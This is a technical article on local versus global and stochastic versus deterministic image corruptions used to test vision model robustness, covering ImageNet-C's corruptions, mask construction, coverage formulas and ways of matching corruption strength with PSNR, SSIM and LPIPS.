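# Local and global image corruptions in tests of vision model robustness

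## What makes a corruption local or global, random or fixed

An image corruption is a change to a picture, such as blur, graininess or a smear across the lens, that leaves the picture's correct label the same. Engineers corrupt test images at increasing strengths to measure how quickly a vision model's performance falls. Each corruption is either global or local, and either stochastic or deterministic. A global corruption alters every pixel at every strength, while a local one alters only some pixels. A stochastic corruption varies randomly each time it is applied, while a deterministic one always changes the same image in the same way.

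### Images, classifiers and the changes that test them

A computer stores a digital image as an array of numbers. In a University of Washington lecture, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) describe a colour picture made of 800 × 600 × 3 integers between 0 and 255, with one number each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A greyscale pixel has a single number, which ranges from 0 for black to 255 for white in Athitsos's *Images and Convolutions*. Corrupting an image changes these numbers. For example, adding 20 to every number brightens the picture, and setting a rectangle of numbers to 0 draws a black box.

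A classifier is a model that takes such an array and picks one label from a fixed list. The usual list for ImageNet, a photograph collection used in much of the work on corruptions, has a thousand labels. Accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly. To measure a classifier's robustness, a tester corrupts the test images and computes the accuracy again at each level of corruption.

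Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, describe a corruption setting by its type, which names the mechanism, and its severity level, which sets the strength. They define a corruption as a change that degrades the input but preserves what it depicts. Their examples show that this condition can fail near the highest severity levels. Noise fills the gaps in a handwritten 5 until it looks like an 8, and falling contrast reduces a dog to a silhouette that could also be a black cat's. A classifier that answers "8" at that point has made no clear mistake, so a severity level is a fair test only if a person can still identify what the image shows.

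A corruption is chosen without reference to the model under test, whereas an adversarial perturbation is computed to make a particular model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define robustness to each using a classifier f and an image x with correct label y. Corruption robustness is the average, over the corruptions c that a model is likely to meet, of the probability that f(c(x)) = y. Adversarial robustness is the minimum, over all changes δ below a small size limit, of the probability that f(x + δ) = y. A model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an adversarial defence which attackers had already broken still made a model much steadier under ordinary noise and blur.

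Papers use "corruption" and "adversarial perturbation" in different ways. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial perturbation as a change that produces a valid input with the same true label, which the classifier gets wrong. An ordinary blur that happens to fool a model fits this definition, because the definition doesn't depend on how the change was made. *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2025) calls both kinds of change "corruptions" and labels them "natural" or "adversarial". For testing, it is useful to separate them by procedure. A tester can corrupt a set of images once and run every model on it, but has to compute adversarial perturbations separately for each model to approximate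 its worst case. "Corruption" is therefore best kept for changes made without knowledge of the model.

Most of the models under test are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image to build features from neighbouring pixels. Each layer combines the outputs of the layer before, so information from distant parts of the image meets only after many layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses an operation called attention, which lets every patch draw on every other from the first layer. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) names both vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, among the large models that developers now train on images from across the web. The difference matters most for local corruptions, because it determines how soon a damaged region can affect the processing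 of the rest of the image and how soon the rest can compensate for the damage.

### Two distinctions and the words "at each level"

In *A Suite of Incremental Image Degradation Operators for Testing Image Classification Algorithms* (2022), Kevin Swingler classified a set of corruptions, each with 30 levels, as global or local and as random or fixed. He defined global and local by how much of the image a corruption changes at each level. Most levels apply the same operation again to the already corrupted image, so a local corruption can eventually alter nearly the whole image.

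His white fog is the clearest case. Each level picks pixel locations at random, up to a fifth of the image, and adds 20 to each of their colour values, up to a maximum of 255. The fog is local because each level changes only some of the pixels, even though it had altered 86% of them by the level at which one convolutional network, ResNet50, fell to half its original accuracy. Someone who looked only at the finished picture would call it global. Under this definition, another level of a local corruption mostly changes new pixels, whereas another level of a global one changes the same pixels further.

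A corruption is global if its operation applies to every pixel, even if some pixels keep the same values. Swingler's fade to black, for example, multiplies every colour value by 0.9, which leaves black pixels unchanged. A blur likewise doesn't change a pixel in the middle of an even blue sky.

A corruption is stochastic if applying it twice to the same image at the same level can give different results, and deterministic otherwise. Each result of a stochastic corruption is one draw. Fixing the seed of the random number generator makes a draw repeatable but doesn't make the corruption deterministic, because another seed would have put the boxes or lines elsewhere. If a tester instead saves one pattern of boxes and lays it over every image, the corruption is deterministic and behaves like dirt on a lens.

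The two distinctions give four combinations:

| | Deterministic | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Uniform blur: every pixel takes the average value of its neighbourhood | Additive Gaussian noise: every value shifts by a random amount from a bell curve |
| Local | A fixed scratch or dead pixel: the same few pixels are wrong in every image | Randomly placed boxes: small black rectangles land somewhere new each time |

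Apart from an adversarial method included for reference, all the local corruptions in Swingler's suite are stochastic and all the global ones are deterministic, so any comparison of local and global corruptions within the suite also compares random ones with fixed ones. The adversarial method follows the model's gradients away from the correct answer. Swingler lists it as local and deterministic, but in his results it changes 100% of the pixels, so "global" looks like the better label.

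The same corruption mechanism can affect a whole image or only part of it. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues express this formally with a mask, an array of ones and zeros the size of the image. Pixels take their corrupted values where the mask is one and keep their original values where it is zero. Such a mask can make any global corruption local. Sunlight that washes out part of a driver's view is a natural example.

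### Other meanings of "local"

In image processing, a local operation computes each new pixel from nearby pixels. Swingler's global blur is local in this sense because it averages over a 5 × 5 square, but it alters the whole picture. Conversely, filling boxes with the photograph's average colour would use every pixel but change only a few.

In research on adversarial perturbations, "local" and "global" have another meaning. Researchers usually rate the threat of a perturbation by its size, for instance the largest change it makes to any single value. Muthukumar and colleagues call such a measure global because the same change gets the same rating on every image. Their alternative is local because it depends on the individual image. It finds the directions that lead from that image towards training images of other classes, and rates a change by how far it goes in any of them. A blur over a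 whole photograph can get a low rating on this scale, so "local" here does not refer to the share of pixels altered. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses the word in a related way, calling a classifier "locally robust" at an image if it gives the same answer for every picture within a set distance of that image.

### ImageNet-C and the cases that are hard to place

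The best-known set of corruptions is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built by applying 15 corruptions at five levels, or "severities", to the validation images of ImageNet. They divided the 15 into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital) and supplied one extra corruption per group so that developers could tune their models without using the test set. The code shows which corruptions are local, which can't be determined from the names alone. YAMLE, a Python library, includes an adapted version of this code, and the settings below are the ones it uses for larger images.

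Salt-and-pepper noise sets scattered pixels to the darkest or brightest possible value and leaves the rest untouched. It is local and stochastic, whereas Gaussian noise covers the whole image. ImageNet-C's version, impulse noise, replaces 3% of the values at the lowest severity level and 27% at the highest. It picks values in the three colour channels independently, so at the highest level about 61% of pixels have at least one wrong value (1 − 0.73³). *SaltAndPepper*, a function in Albumentations, a library for altering training images, applies one mask to all the channels, so the same 27% setting would change only 27% of pixels. Albumentations also offers additive noise that users can apply to every pixel or only within random rectangles.

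Swingler classes JPEG compression as global and deterministic. The encoder divides the image into small blocks and processes every one, and the same picture at the same quality setting comes out the same each time. The result can still look patchy, because of the blocks and because the damage shows most around edges.

Snow is a global corruption because the code first blends the entire picture with a whitened grey version of itself, which has 20% of the weight at the lowest level and 45% at the highest. The code then adds randomly generated streaks, which make snow stochastic. Snow can look like a local corruption because the flakes are small and scattered.

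Spatter, one of the four extra corruptions, imitates splashes on a lens and is local. The code generates a smooth random pattern and paints only the areas where the pattern exceeds a threshold, leaving the other pixels unchanged. The splashes are water at the first three severity levels and mud at the last two, so going from level three to level four changes the substance as well as the amount.

Islam and colleagues describe glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, as "local pixel shuffling". "Local" here refers to the short distance the pixels move, at most four pixels in either direction at the highest level. The code blurs the whole image, swaps pixels with random near neighbours across almost all of it, and blurs it again, so the corruption is global and stochastic. Swingler's swapping of adjacent pixels is similar but local, because it moves only about a twentieth of the pixels at each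 level.

With these cases settled, all 15 corruptions and the extras have a place:

| ImageNet-C group | Global, deterministic | Global, stochastic | Local, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | | Gaussian noise, shot noise (extra: speckle noise) | Impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, zoom (extra: Gaussian blur) | Glass, motion | |
| Weather | Brightness | Snow, frost, fog | (extra: spatter) |
| Digital | Contrast, pixelation, JPEG (extra: saturation) | Elastic distortion | |

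The groups are based on the cause of the damage, so a single group can contain both local and global corruptions. Noise does, and so does weather if spatter is added to it. The groups are also not standard; Islam and colleagues put spatter under noise and brightness under digital. A more serious problem for testers is that only one of the 15 corruptions is local, so an average over ImageNet-C almost entirely measures performance on global corruptions. A model could do badly on partly hidden objects with little effect on its average.

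Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the downloadable files as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every image carries a faint global corruption on top of the intended one. Testers who need the pixels outside a local corruption to stay unchanged can run the code themselves and store the results without lossy compression. The files also fix the random choices, so everyone who downloads the set gets the same fog cloud on a given image, for example, though each image has its own cloud.

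ImageNet-C has also become easier for reasons that may have little to do with robustness. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a vast collection of web images, and readily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur and compression. A model trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-C because its training data included those corruptions. Li and colleagues' replacement benchmark, LAION-C, has six deliberately artificial corruptions. Two of them, overlaid geometric shapes and stickers, hide parts of the picture, so a larger share of the corruptions are local than in ImageNet-C.

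## Building the corruptions and tracking how much of the image they change

Only one of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions is local, so a tester who wants more has to build them. The tester resizes the image to the model's input size, corrupts it, clips the pixel values to the valid range, and saves the mask with the result. Changing the order of these steps changes the corruption, even if the image looks much the same.

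### Resize, corrupt, clip, save

Photographs vary in size, but most classifiers take a fixed size, commonly 224 × 224 pixels. Swingler resized his images before corrupting them, so that changing one pixel changed one pixel of the model's input. Suppose a tester instead gives 2% of the pixels in an 896 × 896 photograph a random colour, then shrinks it by averaging each 4 × 4 block into one pixel. A block stays clean only if all 16 of its pixels do, which has a probability of 0.98¹⁶, or 72%. The noise therefore spreads from 2% of the pixels to 28%, mostly at a sixteenth of the intended strength. Gaussian noise weakens too, because averaging 16 values divides its standard deviation by four.

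Other resizing methods keep one pixel from each block and drop the rest, which would leave about 2% of pixels altered at full strength. The benchmark in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) tests robustness to such differences, using three image decoders and six resizing methods. Tests of anything else should use the same decoder and resizing method for all images, clean and corrupted.

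Resizing images before corrupting them also makes different datasets easier to compare. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) used a corruption that shrinks an image by a factor of two or four and enlarges it again. Large images lose less from this than small ones, so the researchers first resized every image to 256 pixels on its shorter side. Corrupting before resizing makes sense when the corruption imitates a camera. *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data* (2026) applies noise and blur before shrinking the image, as would happen if a poor sensor took the picture and a device then reduced it for transmission.

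*ConwayNet* (2026), a test of a new neural-network design, scales pixel values to run from 0 to 1, corrupts them with noise, clips anything below 0 or above 1, and rounds down to one of the 256 values that an ordinary image file can store. It normalises the image only after these steps, by subtracting the average of the training images and dividing by their standard deviation. Noise added after normalisation would have a different strength. For example, if the training standard deviation is 0.25, noise of 0.1 on the normalised scale is only 0.025 on the original scale.

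Clipping also helps prevent overflow. An 8-bit number can't exceed 255, so in many libraries adding 20 to 250 wraps around to 14, which turns the brightest pixels nearly black. Doing the arithmetic in floating point, clipping the result, and then converting it back to 8 bits avoids this.

The saved mask should mark the pixels the corruption selected. A second mask, made by comparing the clean and corrupted images, marks the pixels that changed. The two can differ. For example, few of the selected pixels change when a black box is drawn over a black coat. Coverage, the fraction of pixels altered so far, comes from the second mask.

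### Turning a global corruption into a local one

With a mask M, any corruption c that leaves objects where they are can be confined to part of an image x. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues write the result as

x_M = M · c(x) + (1 − M) · x

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. If M is one everywhere, the formula gives the global corruption, and if M is zero everywhere, it gives the clean image. The corrupted share of the area is r = S / (H · W), where S is the number of ones in the mask and H and W are the image's height and width.

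The formula corrupts the whole image first and then cuts out the masked region. A blurred region therefore contains some colour from just outside its border. Reduced contrast also depends on pixels outside the region, because the ImageNet-C code in YAMLE pulls each pixel towards the average colour of the whole image rather than that of the masked region. Cropping out the region and corrupting it separately would give different values.

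Wu (2026), in *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors*, used the same formula to compare local and global versions of a corruption in vehicle detection from drones. A baseline detector kept 95.8% of its clean score when blur covered the central 25% of the image, 93.0% when it covered 50%, and 90.1% when it covered the whole image. Blurring the central quarter lowered the score about two-fifths as much as blurring everything. These scores alone can't show whether the patch's position or its edges made the drop so large for its area.

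Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues, who study models that label every pixel of a street scene, choose the regions automatically. They divide each image into a grid of equal patches, select each patch with probability r, and set every pixel in the selected patches to one in the mask. Each image gets a new mask, which the program returns with the corrupted image.

The grid method selects each patch independently with probability r, so average coverage is r, but individual images vary. With P equal patches, the standard deviation of coverage is √(r(1 − r)/P). A 224 × 224 image cut into 56-pixel squares has 16 patches, so at r = 0.5 the standard deviation is 12.5 percentage points. At r = 0.1, about 19% of the images (0.9¹⁶) have no selected patch and enter the corrupted test set unchanged. Choosing a fixed number of patches at random avoids both problems.

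The grid's position matters for vision transformers because the grid may line up with their patches. If a transformer uses 16-pixel patches and the corruption grid has the same size and position, each patch is either wholly corrupted or wholly clean. Shifting the grid eight pixels horizontally and vertically spreads every corrupted square over four patches. Using a random offset for each image prevents the result from depending on one fixed alignment.

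Masks can also follow objects. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) used a segmentation program to outline the foreground and background of ImageNet photographs, then corrupted one or the other at 20 levels. The researchers left out rotation and warping because these alter the entire image. Both move content, so a masked version would show part of a dog shifted relative to the rest. The researchers checked the masks by hand, which limited the set to about 500 images.

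### What the edge of a mask adds

A sharp mask can add lines and corners that weren't in the photograph, and a classifier may respond to these instead of the loss of content. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 × 16 squares of ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Many predictions changed even when the researchers first blacked out the squares that mattered least to the original answer, so lost content is unlikely to be the main cause.

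The colour inside the mask can mislead a model too. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, note that a green patch might suggest grass and the animals often seen on it. They recommend filling the hidden region with a heavily blurred copy of the image, or with a random colour plus noise, and using smooth masks, made for example by enlarging small ones. Their most striking failure came from a mask computed to fool the classifier, so a random mask should usually do less harm.

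Blurring a mask softens its edge but also weakens the corruption just inside the border. The image-editing method in *Cross-domain Compositing with Pretrained Diffusion Models* (2023) softens the edge outwards instead. It repeatedly enlarges the mask by one pixel and takes a weighted sum of the original and enlarged masks. With four masks weighted equally, every original mask pixel keeps the value 1, and the next three rings of pixels get 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The masking formula then blends the clean and corrupted images in those rings. Softening a 50 × 50 square this way expands it to 56 × 56, so the corruption alters 25% more pixels.

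An edge doesn't need softening if it would also be sharp in reality, like the border of a sticker on a road sign. When the edge is only a by-product of the mask, a tester can measure its effect by drawing thin outlines around the selected patches and leaving their contents clean. If accuracy falls almost as much as it does with the full corruption, the edges explain most of the loss.

### Coverage when levels overlap

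Coverage is harder to predict when each level selects new pixels at random, because some of them will already have changed. Suppose that each level alters a random fraction p of the pixels, regardless of earlier levels. A pixel escapes one level with probability 1 − p and all of the first k levels with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The expected coverage after k levels is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Swingler's white fog is a good test of the formula. Each level adds 20 to the colour values of a fifth of the pixels, so after nine levels coverage should be 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%, and the average value should have risen by 9 × 0.2 × 20 = 36. Swingler reports 86% coverage and a rise of exactly 36, from 151 to 187, at the point where ResNet50's accuracy had halved. For EfficientNetB0, another convolutional network, he reports 89% and a rise of 39, close to the 89% and 40 expected after ten levels. The reported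 figures should be slightly lower than the predictions because pixels that are already white can't change.

The match doesn't prove that the first figure belongs to level nine. If the program could pick the same pixel twice within a level, coverage would grow more slowly, as 1 − e^(−0.2k), and reach 86% at level ten, with an average rise of 40 before clipping.

Even when the fog covers most of the image, it does not brighten it uniformly, because some pixels have changed more often than others. After nine levels, 13% of pixels are untouched, 30% have changed once, 30% twice, and about 2% five times or more. Ignoring clipping, the fog brightens the image by 36 on average and adds pixel-to-pixel variation with a standard deviation of 24. A model that fails on white fog may therefore be failing because of this variation rather than the overall brightening.

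Swingler's random noise spreads much more slowly because each level recolours only 2% of the pixels. After all 30 levels, it has covered 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, of the image. The total is less than 30 × 2% = 60% because some pixels are recoloured more than once.

Randomly placing n boxes larger than a pixel, with an average area of A pixels, covers about 1 − e^(−nA/N) of an image with N pixels. This formula can reveal errors in published figures. Swingler's local blur replaces small rectangles, averaging 36 pixels in area, with their average colour. On a 224 × 224 image, 1,792 rectangles should cover 72%, and he reports 70%. But he also reports 70% for 896 rectangles, which should cover only 47%. One of the two entries is probably wrong, and a saved mask would show which.

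### Nested and independent levels

Severity levels are nested when each one adds to the previous level's image, and independent when each starts from the clean image with a new random draw. White fog has nested levels. The ImageNet-C code produces independent levels because it draws new random numbers every time it runs, so snow at level four has different flakes from snow at level three.

Hendrycks and Dietterich used both designs in ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C that tests whether a model's answer stays the same while a photograph changes slightly. Each sequence has more than 30 frames. In sequences such as snow, brightness and rotation, each frame after the first alters the previous one, while in the noise sequences it adds newly sampled faint noise to the clean photograph.

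Nested levels make it easier to compare one level with the next, because only the added damage differs. They suit tests that measure the level at which a model first fails on each image. However, chance placements persist, so if a box hides a dog's face at level two, the face stays hidden up to level 30. With independent levels, a bad placement affects only one level, but an image can become easier to recognize as the level rises because the new boxes miss the dog. Running several nested sequences for each image, each with its own seed, preserves the direct comparison between levels and reduces the effect of chance.

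A tester can also nest the levels without applying the corruption repeatedly by giving each pixel one random number between 0 and 1. At every level, the tester starts from the clean image and corrupts the pixels whose number is below the target coverage. Each mask then contains the previous one, no pixel changes twice, and coverage stays close to the target. For Gaussian noise, the tester can similarly save one noise pattern and multiply it by a larger amount at each level. Adding fresh noise each time increases the strength more slowly because the variances of independent noise add, so four rounds with a standard deviation of 0.08 give 0.16 rather than 0.32.

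Repeating a global, deterministic corruption does not increase coverage, which is already 100% at the first level. After one pass of Swingler's global blur, each pixel depends on a 5 × 5 square of the original image. A second pass averages those averages, which widens the square to 9 × 9. After k passes the square is 4k + 1 pixels wide, or 121 pixels after 30 passes.

Pixels near the edge of that square have very little weight, so its width overstates the blur. Each pass adds 2 to the variance of the blur in each direction, so k passes give a standard deviation of √(2k) pixels. Doubling the standard deviation therefore takes four times as many passes. After 30 passes, the result is close to a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 7.7 pixels, somewhat more than the 6 pixels at the top level of ImageNet-C's extra blur. Coverage can't distinguish these levels, so a global corruption needs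 a measure of how much the pixels change.

### Mistakes that show up in the results

Several construction mistakes leave recognisable signs:

| Sign in the results | Likely mistake | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse noise has little effect, especially on large photographs | Resizing after corruption | Count the altered pixels in the model's actual input |
| Accuracy levels off while the strength setting keeps rising | Clipping absorbs the extra strength | Measure the change after clipping |
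| Some corrupted images give exactly the same output as the clean ones | Empty masks, or a later crop that removes the damage | List coverage image by image |
| Heavy local corruption barely lowers accuracy | Masks miss the object | Lay the masks over outlines of the objects |
| A local corruption has nearly 100% coverage at level one | Lossy storage | Compare the saved file with the array in memory |

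Clipping is easy to overlook because the settings still look evenly spaced. *ConwayNet* extends ImageNet-C's five levels of Gaussian noise to nine, with standard deviations of up to 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a mid-grey pixel, clipping affects about 19% of values at 0.38, the top ImageNet-C level, and 68% at 1.2. No value of such a pixel can move by more than 0.5. Clipping also limits Swingler's fade to white, which multiplies every value by 1.1 at each level. A value of 151 reaches the maximum of 255 at the sixth of 30 levels, after which only darker parts of the picture can change.

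Cropping an image after corrupting it can raise or lower the corruption's coverage. The example code in the tutorial for the software library TorchUncertainty corrupts a 256 × 256 image and then keeps the central 224 × 224 pixels, discarding 23% of the area. This matters little for a global corruption, but it can change the coverage of a local one. A central square that covered 25% of the image before the crop covers 33% afterward, and damage confined to the outer 16 pixels disappears.

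Random masks can miss the object or vary so much in size that the severity levels overlap. In *iSight* (2026), a test of a model that interprets stained tissue samples, the second level hides two random rectangles, each covering 2% to 8% of the image, and the fourth hides four, each covering 2% to 15%. One image at level four might lose 8% of its area while another at level two loses 16%. Researchers can separate these cases by measuring how much of the image and of the object each mask hides, then grouping the results by those amounts.

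Lossy storage can change accuracy as well as coverage. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested a network they had trained on noisy images. With ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 57% when they applied the noise in memory but 10% on the released JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) accordingly lists "in memory" and "on disk" corruptions separately. For a new test set, PNG files or raw arrays preserve the 8-bit values exactly.

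## Setting strengths so that local and global corruptions can be compared

A level number gives a setting's place in a sequence but not its strength. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured corruptions on 5,000 photographs from COCO, a collection for testing object detectors. They found that at level 1, ImageNet-C's fog, a global corruption, has roughly 300 times the squared error of its spatter, a local one. If a model did worse on fog than on spatter at that level, the result would not be evidence that global corruptions are worse in general.

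Any claim that local corruptions are worse than global ones, or the reverse, depends on how the tester matched their strengths. The tester can match the number of pixels changed, the size of the change, its visibility or its effect on people, and these methods often give different settings.

### Coverage, squared error and norms

Coverage can rank local corruptions by extent but can't match them to global ones, which start at 100%.

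Mean squared error (MSE) combines extent and size. If δ₁ to δₙ are the changes to an image's n colour values, then

MSE = (δ₁² + … + δₙ²) / n

The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means a weaker corruption. A fall of 10 dB means ten times the squared error, and doubling the change to every pixel lowers PSNR by 6 dB.

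Research on adversarial perturbations more often uses p-norms. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, apply them to random corruptions too. The general formula is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Setting p = 2 in the Lp norm gives the L2 norm, which equals √(n · MSE), where n is the number of colour values in the image. For images of the same size, it therefore ranks corruptions exactly as MSE and PSNR do. As p grows, the largest change dominates, and the L∞ norm equals the size of that change. The L0 "norm" counts the values that changed. Dividing it by n gives the fraction of colour values that changed, which is similar to coverage, except that coverage counts pixels.

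Suppose one corruption changes every pixel of a greyscale image by 10 grey levels and another changes 4% of the pixels by 50. The first has an MSE of 10² = 100 and the second has an MSE of 0.04 × 50² = 100, so both have a PSNR of 28.1 dB. But the first changes 25 times as many pixels, and its largest change is a fifth of the second's.

Changing a fraction f of the pixels by an amount a gives an MSE of fa², so a local change must be 1/√f times as large as a global one to match it in squared error. If the tester matches the largest change instead, the local corruption alters 4% of the pixels by only 10 levels, which gives an MSE of 4. It will nearly always look milder, because it makes the same change as the global corruption to far fewer pixels. Matching squared error makes the local corruption much harsher on the pixels it alters, so either corruption could look milder overall.

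A small local corruption can't always be made strong enough to match a global one. Painting part of a mid-grey image black changes each painted pixel by 128, so black boxes covering 4% of the image can't lower PSNR below 20 dB. To match ImageNet-C's level-3 Gaussian noise, which Becker and colleagues measured at 15.8 dB, the boxes would have to cover at least 10% of the image. If a corruption's damage is evenly spread, using a mask to restrict it to a quarter of the image divides MSE by four and raises PSNR by 6 dB.

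### Measures that depend on the pattern

Coverage, MSE and the norms stay the same if the same changes move to different places in the image. The structural similarity index, SSIM, does depend on their arrangement. It compares the clean image x and the corrupted image y in small windows:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

Here μ is the average value in the window, σ² is the variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two images. The constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images, prevent division by zero. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

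The table lists SSIM scores for four versions of the equal-error example, each with an MSE of 100. The starting image is a uniform mid-grey, 224 × 224 pixels, and the SSIM windows are 11 × 11 pixels.

| Change | Coverage | Largest change | SSIM (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 to every pixel | 100% | 10 | 1.00 |
| Add or subtract 10 at random at every pixel | 100% | 10 | 0.37 |
| Add 50 to 4% of pixels, scattered | 4% | 50 | 0.41 |
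| Add 50 to one square covering 4% | 4% | 50 | 0.97 |

On this image, SSIM differs much more between smooth and grainy changes than between global and local ones. SSIM also depends on the photograph. In a textured window with a variance of 1,000, the random change of 10 gives an SSIM of 0.95, so the same noise counts as milder on a lawn than on a clear sky.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes the clean and corrupted images through a trained image-recognition network and adds up weighted differences between their features at several layers. Its developers fitted the weights to people's judgements of which images look more alike. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean stronger corruption.

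Matching two corruptions on LPIPS can be a problem when the network inside LPIPS resembles the model under test. Doing so partly matches the corruptions' effects on the model's own features, which could hide the difference the tester wants to measure.

### What the measures show on COCO

Becker and colleagues describe each corruption by its cause and its visible effect. The four causes are the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing (which includes compression), and data transfer. The eleven effects include noise, blur, colour shifts, occlusion and changes over time. Combining causes and effects gives twelve groups. Separating cause from effect is useful because corruptions that look alike can have different causes. An out-of-focus lens, a moving camera and smoothing software all produce blur, but the blur increases with different physical settings in each case.

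Like ImageNet-C's own groups, these mix local and global corruptions, so a tester has to add that distinction.

The researchers kept the original levels of 59 corruptions and measured each level with PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. Nineteen corruptions come from ImageNet-C and its extensions, 24 from research on how people judge image quality, and 16 imitate camera and system failures. These are some of the averages for the ImageNet-C set:

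| Corruption | Kind | PSNR in dB, level 1 | PSNR in dB, level 5 | LPIPS, level 1 | LPIPS, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatter | Local | 38.7 | 16.9 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Impulse noise | Local | 20.0 | 10.4 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Gaussian noise | Global | 22.3 | 10.6 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Fog | Global | 13.9 | 11.8 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Gaussian blur | Global | 27.5 | 20.8 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

Fog and Gaussian noise show how the measures can disagree. At level 1, fog has about seven times the squared error of the noise, yet its LPIPS is lower. Fog changes large areas smoothly and leaves many outlines visible, whereas noise disturbs fine detail everywhere. Matching the two on PSNR would require considerably weaker fog, while matching them on LPIPS would require stronger fog.

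The same problem affects comparisons of local and global corruptions. Spatter and fog at level 5 have nearly equal LPIPS, but fog has about three times the squared error. Impulse and Gaussian noise are better matched at level 5, where they differ by less than 0.2 dB in PSNR and less than 0.01 in LPIPS, so testers can use them to compare a local and a global corruption without adjusting the strength of either.

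Levels are also not always in order of strength. Elastic distortion has a PSNR of 14.4 dB at level 1 and 12.8 dB at level 2, but between 18 and 19 dB at the three higher levels, so the first two levels change the image most. The same level of the same corruption can also differ in strength between sources. ImageNet-C's Gaussian blur at level 1 has almost the same PSNR as level 3 of the Gaussian blur used in image-quality research.

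The measurements also point to probable faults in the code. Five of the 24 image-quality corruptions, including impulse noise and coloured blocks, have a PSNR of 50 dB at every level, which is the value the researchers assign to practically unchanged images. JPEG compression in the same set falls to 0.5 dB at level 5, which would mean that pixel values typically change by about 240 out of 255, more than real compression can cause. The SSIM figures also need care, because two blurs with PSNRs near 21 dB have 1 − SSIM values of 0.03 in one set and 0.39 in another. PSNR and LPIPS are safer for comparisons between the sets.

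Becker and colleagues then ran an object detector, YOLOv10-m, on every corruption and level. They scored it by mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it labels and outlines them. They report that, at the same level, different corruptions can lower the score by very different amounts, and that ImageNet-C corruptions usually lower it more than the image-quality ones. They attribute this larger drop to different aims, since ImageNet-C's designers wanted to stress models and image-quality researchers wanted a range of visible differences. But if the detector test used the same code as the measurements, five of the image-quality corruptions had almost no effect, which would exaggerate the gap. The camera and system failures caused some abrupt losses unlike those from the other two sets.

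The researchers repeated the tests with three more detectors, including RT-DETR, a transformer. In all these tests, elastic distortion moves the objects but not the boxes used to score the detections, so part of the measured drop in performance comes from scoring against misplaced boxes.

### Equal scores don't guarantee equal difficulty

Muthukumar and colleagues show that the size of a change can be a poor guide to whether it destroys an image's content. They altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an L∞ norm of 240 out of 255. The fruit was still recognisable after Gaussian noise, motion blur and a change in saturation, but the fourth change turned the photograph into an image of another class.

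They also tested 150 corruptions (30 types at five levels each) on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared these with changes that do alter the label, made by subtracting one photograph from another of a different class. No limit on the L∞ norm separated the two groups, because any limit low enough to exclude the label-altering changes also excluded several of the corruptions. L∞ is especially unhelpful for local corruptions, because turning a single white pixel black already gives the largest possible value.

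For each training photograph of another class, the researchers' own measure takes the distance that a change moves the image in the direction of that photograph and divides it by half the distance between the two. The score is the largest result, so a score of 1 means that the change moved the image halfway. Limits on this score allowed most of the corruptions while excluding the label-changing differences. So did limits on DreamSim, a perceptual measure tuned on human judgements of similarity. However, the researchers assumed that all 150 corruptions preserve the label, even though they note that the strongest weather and digital corruptions tend to remove most of the useful content.

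Matching two corruptions on a measure of appearance doesn't ensure that they affect a model equally either. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of person detection in aerial search and rescue, includes smoke haze and dust haze with almost the same contrast. At the highest level, the standard deviation of brightness is 0.0475 for smoke and 0.0489 for dust. But the detector YOLOv11 found 39% of the people in smoke and 6% in dust. The benchmark uses contrast only to check that each haze gets stronger from level to level.

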